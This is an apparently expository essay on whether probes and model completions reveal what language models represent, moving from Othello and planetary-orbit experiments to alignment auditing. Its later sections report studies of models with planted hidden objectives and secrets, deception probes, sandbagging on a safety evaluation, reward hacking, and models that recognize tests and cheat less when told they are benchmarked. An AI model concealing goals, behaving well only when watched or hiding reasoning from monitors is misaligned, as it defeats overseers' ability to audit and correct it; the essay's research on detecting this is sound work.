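The transformer, the kind of network GPT models use, did not rely more on the board after learning to predict moves, as measured by the two state scores. But the same training raised its accuracy by 20 percentage points on a new task that depends on the board.

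The published data do not support Vafa and colleagues' claim that networks with better state scores also did better on three such tasks. They combine the scores into one ratio, the same-state score divided by one minus the different-state score, and give its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without a sign. Recalculating the correlations from the scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new tasks. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained network, whose ratio is about five times as high as any other. The state scores may still describe how a model extrapolates from very few examples, but they have not been shown to predict how well it does on new tasks.

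### Different boards with the same legal moves

Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models treat such boards as alike, so they split the different-state score by whether the boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 when they did and 0.625 when they didn't, and all five kinds of network showed this pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned models to write out the board, the boards the models got wrong often still allowed exactly the right moves.

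Boards with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. The test covered only a small part of the game, because all its inputs came from 210 openings that reach the same board after ten moves.

Nanda and colleagues found related evidence inside their model. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the model updates the board before working out the legal moves. The reverse order appeared even when the researchers checked only the squares that make each move legal. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Editing the model's internal board still worked in late positions, reducing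 the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves.

A model trained only on legal moves gains little from distinguishing boards that allow the same moves. The differences matter later, when they affect which moves are legal, but a transformer can go back to the full list of moves played at every turn, so its activations at one turn do not have to contain the whole board.

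*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a philosophical account in which understanding comes in degrees, and a network understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", meaning that it relies on fragments that each work locally instead of on a few general principles.

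### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Planetary orbits make the difference between prediction and explanation especially clear. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits in the 17th century by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The force *F* between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and their distance *r*. *G* is a constant.

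Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet has not moved.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in systems with one planet, and had a program search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. They ran the search on five samples of test data and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance.

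For comparison, they built an "oracle", a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. The formula search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The examples were therefore enough for a system that compared planets by their true state to make predictions that yielded the law.

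Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, because a search for a formula that fits poor predictions will return an arbitrary one, and may return a different one for another sample. It is safer to conclude that the fine-tuned model did not predict forces according to Newton's law.

They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, without being told that the force values were forces. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor. Such models can state Newton's law when asked, so being able to state a law does not ensure that a model will recognize it in unlabeled numbers.

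Predicting a planet's next position often requires little information about force. The model received positions rounded to a grid with squares 0.0143 astronomical units (AU) wide, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Suppose a program assumes that a planet will move by the same amount this week as last week. For a planet 1 AU from a star like the Sun, gravity makes that prediction wrong by about 0.0145 AU, or one grid square. At Jupiter's distance, the error is 27 times smaller. Half of the training data used weekly steps, and most of the simulated planets were more than 1 AU from their star. The other half used six-month steps, for which gravity matters more.

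### Does fine-tuning measure the model or change it?

Failure after fine-tuning does not prove that the original model lacked the information. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged model. They tested both on 50 data sets with conditions outside the range of the original training data.

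| How they predicted the force | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning the whole model weakened its encoding of the planet's speed and distance but hardly affected its encoding of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute the weakening to the fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. They argue that the data varied too little for the model to preserve what it had learned.

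This objection is strongest for Vafa and colleagues' experiment on our solar system, which has only one star. It does not explain the failure to recover Newton's law from thousands of simulated systems, whose stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. A correlation of 0.91 also does not show that the model contains Newton's law, because any quantity that shrinks with distance will correlate with the force. The formula that Internò and colleagues derived from their probe included a 1/*r*² term, but also a term that is not in the law.

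Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' models predicted poorly, and the linear probe had an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%, most likely because the network learned the task from the new labels.

A model may also have the right information that fine-tuning fails to use. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a model on seven geometry tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The model saw only code names for the cities, yet its activations formed a recognizable world map. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and taught them to the model through one task at a time. After training on angles, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant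 extent, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. A model with the same initial map can therefore pass or fail a transfer test depending on which task introduces the new material. Park suggests that either the map is fragmented or training does not reach the right part of it.

Vafa and colleagues still have a good reason to use fine-tuning, because developers adapt models to new tasks this way and need to know what a model will do afterward. A probe may also find several versions of the state in the activations without showing which one the model relies on. In Othello, the length of fine-tuning made little difference. Between 10 and 500 training steps, the transformer's same-state score fell from 0.775 to 0.714 and its different-state score rose from 0.585 to 0.629, so gradual damage from fine-tuning is not an obvious explanation for its low scores.

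### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied to the orbit experiment by changing the model's design. They made three changes:

1. *Continuous positions.* The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each one its own vector, which started out random. Neighboring intervals therefore had nothing in common at first. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a model that does not represent positions accurately will struggle to compute distances. Liu and colleagues gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
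2. *Noise in past positions.* A model that predicts continuous positions builds on its own small errors, which can send a planet into the sun or out of the system. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the model to correct for such errors.
3. *A short memory.* The model saw only the current position and the one before it, which are enough to predict the next position with Newton's laws if the steps are short.

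With the first two changes and a memory of 100 positions, the model predicted well, but it represented orbits more as Kepler did. Linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With a memory of only two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Forces therefore appeared in the activations only when the model could not fit a curve to a long stretch of the orbit. The model with the longer memory predicted better because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

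The R² of 0.999 does not by itself show that the model calculates a force in order to predict the next position. For short steps of length Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (*F*/*m*) × Δt²

where *m* is the planet's mass. Suppose a planet moving along a line is at 10, then 11, and the model correctly predicts 11.9. The force term is 11.9 − 22 + 10 = −0.1, a small pull backward. As with the overlapping circles, a linear probe can do this subtraction itself if the activations contain all three positions. A model with a memory of two positions has to work from exactly the two that the subtraction needs.

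The experiment was also simpler than the original because all the planets orbited a fixed sun whose mass never varied. The probes therefore could not test whether the model had learned how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not change the model's internal representation of force or fine-tune the model on a new task. Their result shows that design affects which quantities a probe can find, but not whether their model would pass Vafa and colleagues' transfer test.

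### Which claims the tests support

The tests support different claims about the board and the force: that they are decodable, used, expressed, or general enough for new tasks.

| Claim | Board, Othello models | Force, original orbit model | Force, model with a memory of two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | yes | approximately | yes |
| Used | yes | not tested | not tested |
| Expressed | only the part that affects legal moves | only through the path of the planet | only through the path of the planet |
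| Generalizes to new tasks | partly | not after fine-tuning | not tested |

The predicted moves do not fully specify the board, because different boards can allow the same moves. This is compatible with the successful edits, which show only that the model uses the board when it chooses moves. The evidence on new tasks is mixed. Training on moves helped the transformer judge which player had more discs, but its same-state score shows that it did not treat lists of moves that led to the same board alike.

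The original orbit model's accurate completions are poor evidence that it learned Newton's law, since a model can predict positions by fitting curves. Its failure to predict forces after fine-tuning is strong evidence against its having the concept on the ability view. On the representation view, the probe's partial success leaves the question open until someone changes the encoded force and checks whether the predicted path changes to match.

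The Othello results come from different networks. The probing and editing experiments used eight layers, while the transformer that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned had twelve. A more direct test would fine-tune one model to judge which player has more discs, then edit its activations to change the color of a disc. If the answer changed whenever the edit changed the majority, the model would be using its internal representation of the board for the new task.

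## What should an alignment auditor conclude when probes and completions disagree?

Researchers can check both a probe and a model's predictions against the true Othello board or the true force on a planet. Alignment auditors rarely have a known answer to check against when they ask whether a model has a hidden goal, deceives people, recognizes tests or withholds something it knows.

A model may also have a reason to hide what the auditor is looking for. BERT gained nothing by choosing the wrong verb, but a model with an unintended goal might behave well during a test to make its developers more likely to release it. Good behavior could then mean that the model lacks the goal or is hiding it. A probe might help distinguish these cases, but training one requires labeled examples, and confirmed examples of concealment are scarce.

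### Models with planted secrets

One way to get reliable labels is to train a model to have a known behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes auditing games, in which researchers usually do this and then measure how much a tool helps an auditor uncover the hidden behavior.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then exploited others it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams investigated it without knowing any of this. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not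 find it. The result does not show how much access to the activations helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared individual tools on three kinds of model.

| Model | What it knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word, such as "gold" | Gives hints but never says the word |
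| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt | Follows the instruction but does not reveal it |
| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | Gives advice that fits, but denies knowing |

A small language model served as the auditor and guessed the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool. The internal tools included a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The most successful behavioral tool was a completion test, in which the researchers wrote the first words of the secret-keeping model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and had the model continue.

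When the researchers asked for the secret directly, these completions revealed it more than 90% of the time for the side-constraint and user-gender models. The internal tools also helped with those two models, but less, and almost nothing worked for the Taboo model. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the activations often don't represent it.

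The internal tools were more useful on ordinary requests, where the model had to use its secret to answer. An earlier experiment in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) shows why. A similar model gave hints about the word "smile" without ever writing it, but the logit lens showed the word's probability peaking around layers 30 to 37. An auditor who suspects that a model knows something should therefore record activations both when asking about it and during a task that requires it.

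Planted secrets can be too easy to find. In a first draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and user-gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations toward the secret and made the internal tools look unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. They corrected this by adding at least ten times as many unrelated examples. But each secret still came from a single round of training, and a secret that developed gradually might be more spread out in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* also warns that success with planted behaviors may not carry over to natural ones.

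### Probes for strategic deception

Other researchers have tried to detect deception without planting it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

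The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defense.

One of them, Bilal Chughtai, later co-wrote *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate such probes. The paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome, so labeling a response as strategic deception requires claims about what the model believes and wants. The paper describes three ways the label can be wrong.

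- *The behavior may be a reflex.* A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without considering what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be similar. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, acts on a belief about how the opponent will react.
- *The model may be playing a role.* In the insider-trading test, the prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. In MASK, a benchmark for honesty, one prompt casts it as an agent guarding secret documents, and the President asks whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, along with a description of its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. An actor who speaks false lines on stage is not trying to deceive the audience.
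- *The prompt may have changed what the model believes.* When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. With the MASK roles, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore have been closer to a mistake than to a lie.

Because of these problems, the probe's high AUC could reflect a difference between fiction and ordinary conversation, or between following two kinds of instruction. The problems do not show that the probe failed.

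Better labels for the probe would have to come from behavior. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, habit is a likelier explanation than deception. Researchers can similarly test a model on counterfactual inputs, varying what the prompt says about the other person's beliefs or about what a lie would achieve, and check whether the model's answers change accordingly.

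Smith and colleagues also consider easier sources of labels. A probe could target any statement the model knows to be false, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. They could instead use the model's written reasoning to label deception, since current models usually write out a plan for their most sophisticated deception. But deception without a written plan would then be labeled honest, and the probe might detect only the language of plotting.

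Even with perfect labels, a probe will work on new kinds of deception only if different deceptive acts have something in common inside the model, and they might not. A chess program can repeatedly use the same kind of attack because its search keeps finding it, without any internal state that represents that kind of attack. Smith and colleagues think this exact mechanism is unlikely in language models, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behavior need not have a single internal cause for a probe to find.

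### Does the model recognize the test?

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result is a poor guide to its behavior after release, even though recognizing a test is not deceptive in itself. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

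The absence of such remarks is not reassuring either. The UK AI Security Institute compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's system card, a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
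| Mentions the test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies the test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |

An auditor who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests. But the second measure also has a weakness, because the question may lead a model to consider something it had not considered during the test.

A probe could avoid this problem by reading activations from the original interaction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 probes of the kind Noël examined, one for each combination of 80 layers and six data sets. It compared the best ones with random directions and with classifiers that used only a prompt's length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar method to models of different sizes and reported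 that awareness increases with size, but Noël later found that whether such a trend rises or falls depends on the wording of the prompts.

Heidari and colleagues compared a probe for test awareness with what six open models wrote. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated real user requests from test questions with an AUC above 0.7. But when the models answered 1,000 MASK questions three times each, another language model found no sign that they were aware of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The rank correlation between the probe's score and signs of awareness in the responses never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

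These results do not show that the models hid their awareness. The real requests and the test questions came from different collections, so the probe may have responded to differences in style or subject. The low correlation is also unsurprising, because all the questions in that comparison came from one benchmark and visible awareness was rare. Adding the probe's direction to the activations increased visible awareness in several models, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but as with other steering results, this does not show that the models normally use the direction.

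### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

Donnelly and colleagues made a model whose awareness of being tested they could label in each conversation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training made the model use the symbol without discussing tests in its reasoning.

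The symbol partly reflects the intended concept. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used it 5.0% of the time. The rate rose to 94.3% when the prompt said the conversation was a test, and fell to zero when the prompt said it was not. But without such a statement, the model mainly responded to the format of exam questions. It marked 99.7% of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but missed most safety tests. The original Qwen model sometimes remarked on the suspicious intent of those tests, so the symbol does not capture every kind of awareness.

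The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built all their tools on the original model, because an auditor would not know what the symbol meant. The table shows results for the best of ten probes trained on written reasoning that mentioned tests, and for a probe built from prompts that announce a test or a real user. It also shows the effect of steering the model along the second probe's direction.

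| Prompts | AUC, best probe | AUC, prompt-based probe | Symbol used normally | Steered toward "test" | Steered toward "real use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| EvalAwareBench (test awareness) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers (test awareness) | 0.53 | 0.44 | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |

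The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661, and it did no better than chance on the two collections designed to study test awareness. The high scores on BBH are misleading because its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

Steering along the prompt-based direction strongly affected the symbol in three of the four collections, even though the direction could not predict the symbol there. A direction that controls a behavior can therefore be useless for detecting it. Two other tools that describe activations in words did about as well as the best probe, with median AUCs of 0.717 and 0.632.

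These results show that an auditor with existing tools could easily miss the model's awareness, but the activations may still contain the information. Nobody trained a probe on the symbol itself to check. Such a probe would not help an auditor who has no labels, but it would show whether the activations lack the information or the existing tools fail to detect it.

### Measuring whether awareness changes behavior

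Developers now combine several methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but these can still be false, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, including changing the prompts.

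Anthropic's system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence. The evidence met the standard in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that these figures do not show how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

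A counterfactual input can measure that effect. In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With that line, the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

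This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Besides revealing the test, the added line may have drawn the model's attention to its conduct. A line asking the model to take care, without mentioning a benchmark, would help separate these effects. Still, the experiment addresses how far test results might overstate good behavior, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

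### Must interpretability start from behavior?

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers should not start by looking for beliefs and goals in activations. Researchers usually list the features of a belief, such as being mostly accurate, fitting with other beliefs and guiding action, and then look for an internal state that has them. The paper's main objection is that states other than beliefs can have the same features.

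Their example is acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. A lawyer may plan a defense on the assumption that a client is innocent without believing it. The assumption guides what the lawyer does and fits with the rest of the case, just as a belief would. To tell acceptance from belief, an observer has to see how the lawyer acts in other situations, such as deciding whether to lend the client money. A probe trained on true and false sentences cannot make this distinction.

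Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with what a model does across many contexts, varying its instructions, prompts, tools and the earlier conversation. They borrow an argument from neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in a 2017 article that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. A scientist has to observe birds flying before asking what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability has a role, but not the largest one.

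The best objection to relying on behavior is that a model may act differently when someone is watching. Smith and colleagues report a common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest model by its behavior. Varying the context doesn't help if the model recognizes every variation as a test. Friedman and Duede mention this possibility but don't say how behavioral analysis should deal with it.

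The reply matters more for recent models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers expect reading outputs and written reasoning to catch fewer problems as models do more thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. These changes also weaken the case for using written reasoning to label deception.

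The reply shows that behavior may not be enough, but researchers still need it to decide what a probe detects. They can validate a probe in situations where they trust the behavior and then use it where they don't. However, a probe that works on a model with nothing to conceal may not work on one that does have something to conceal.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Interpretability may be easier to apply to reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, than to deception. Auditors can often check for cheating by inspecting the solution, so they have better labels. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that probes can detect. But Goodfire, which sells interpretability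 tools, claims more in its title than detection alone would justify. A signal that accompanies cheating shows that a model "knows" it is cheating only if the signal represents cheating rather than, for example, an unusual kind of code.

### Four possible outcomes

The table shows what an auditor can conclude from each combination of results. For probes, "Yes" means the concept is decodable. For completion tests, it means the model's completions show the concept.

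| Probe | Completion | Possible explanations | Earlier case | Next test | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the concept, or both tests respond to the same cue | Singular and plural in BERT | Change the activations; test inputs on which the concept and the cue differ | The model expresses the concept, and uses it if the intervention works |
| Yes | No | A biased threshold, a competing answer, unused information, a probe that did the work itself, or concealment | The small Qwen3 model that answered "YES" 1,200 times | Examine the logit margin, then change the activations | The information is decodable |
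| No | Yes | The probe missed the encoding, or a shortcut produced the right answers | Othello models, whose linear probes for black and white discs did poorly | Try other labels, layers and probes; alter the inputs; run a transfer test | The model behaves as the concept requires on the inputs tested |
| No | No | The concept is absent, or neither test brought it out | The same Qwen3 model following an ant for four to six moves | Run both tests on a model known to have the concept | Neither test found the concept under these conditions |

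The second row is the most likely to lead to an accusation of deception. Suppose a model says it does not know a user's gender, but a probe predicts the user's gender. The auditor can first make the model choose between "male" and "female" and examine the logit margin. If the margin separates male from female users, the information is available in the output and the refusal only hides it, much as a poor threshold does.

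If the margin shows nothing, the probe may have inferred gender from clues that the model never combined. To test whether the model uses the information, the auditor can change the encoded gender and check whether the model's advice changes. The auditor should also check how the advice changes, because Tiwari and colleagues found with their truth probe that an intervention can alter many answers without making them more honest.

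Even a model that uses the information may deny having it without intending to conceal it. It may have learned that assistants should not guess a user's gender, or a competing answer may have scored higher, as when a model calls a blue banana yellow. Villuri and colleagues' three diagnoses (miscalibrated, concealed and absent) do not separate these cases from intentional concealment, because "concealed" means only that activations reveal more than margins do. To support a claim of intentional concealment, the auditor would need to show that the denial depends on its consequences, for example that the model denies the knowledge only when admitting it would put the model at a disadvantage.

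In the third row, an auditor should not dismiss worrying behavior because of a negative probe result. If a model repeatedly sabotages its work in a fair test, its developers have a problem even if a deception probe finds nothing. The behavior might be a reflex, as Smith and colleagues would point out, but a reflex can still do harm. The probe result affects how the auditor explains the behavior and perhaps how the developers fix it.

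The fourth row is more reassuring if the same tests usually find something that is there. Almost no method recovered the Taboo model's word through direct questions, although the word was certainly in the model. A clean result from that procedure on another model would therefore be very weak evidence that the model has no secret. An auditor can estimate the chance of a miss by planting a similar secret in a copy of the model under audit and running the full procedure on it. This estimate will probably be too low if natural secrets are harder to find than planted ones.

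### How likely is it that a flagged case is real?

Auditors also have to consider how rare the behavior is. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves deception, and a probe catches 95% of the deceptive conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are deceptive and 99,900 are honest. The probe flags 95 of the deceptive ones and 999 of the honest ones, so the probability that a flagged conversation is deceptive is

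95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

The probe is still useful because it narrows 100,000 conversations to 1,094 and keeps nearly all the deceptive ones, but more than nine in ten of the conversations it flags are not deceptive.

The auditor now gives each flagged conversation a behavioral test, such as changing what the model would gain from a lie. Suppose the result is positive for 80% of deceptive conversations and 4% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/4 = 20, which means that a positive result is 20 times as likely if the conversation is deceptive. If the two tests make their errors independently, the odds multiply:

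(95 / 999) × 20 ≈ 1.9

Odds of 1.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 66%. That justifies a serious investigation, though about one in three of these conversations would be honest.

The calculation fails if both tests make the same mistake. Suppose both flag role-play as deception, so that the behavioral test is also positive for 80% of role-play.

| Result | Deceptive conversations | Honest conversations | Chance of deception |
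|---|---|---|---|
| Probe positive | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Both positive, independent errors | 76 | 40 | 66% |
| Both positive, half of the probe's false alarms are role-play | 76 | 420 | 15% |
| Both positive, all of the probe's false alarms are role-play | 76 | 799 | 9% |

In the last row, the second test adds nothing, but an auditor who assumed independence would report 66%. To avoid this mistake, the auditor should measure the second test's errors on honest conversations that the probe has flagged, rather than on all honest conversations.

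A negative behavioral result can mislead for a similar reason. If the errors are independent, it lowers the probability of deception from 9% to about 2%. But if a deceptive model would recognize the test and behave honestly throughout, the result is negative whether or not the model is deceptive, so the probability stays at about 9%.

The false alarm rate may also be higher than 1% in the conversations an auditor examines. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the 1% rate on chat unrelated to deception, and it could be higher in conversations with more fiction, secrets or bargaining. At 5%, the probe would flag 4,995 honest conversations along with the 95 deceptive ones, and the chance that a flagged conversation is deceptive would fall from 9% to 2%.
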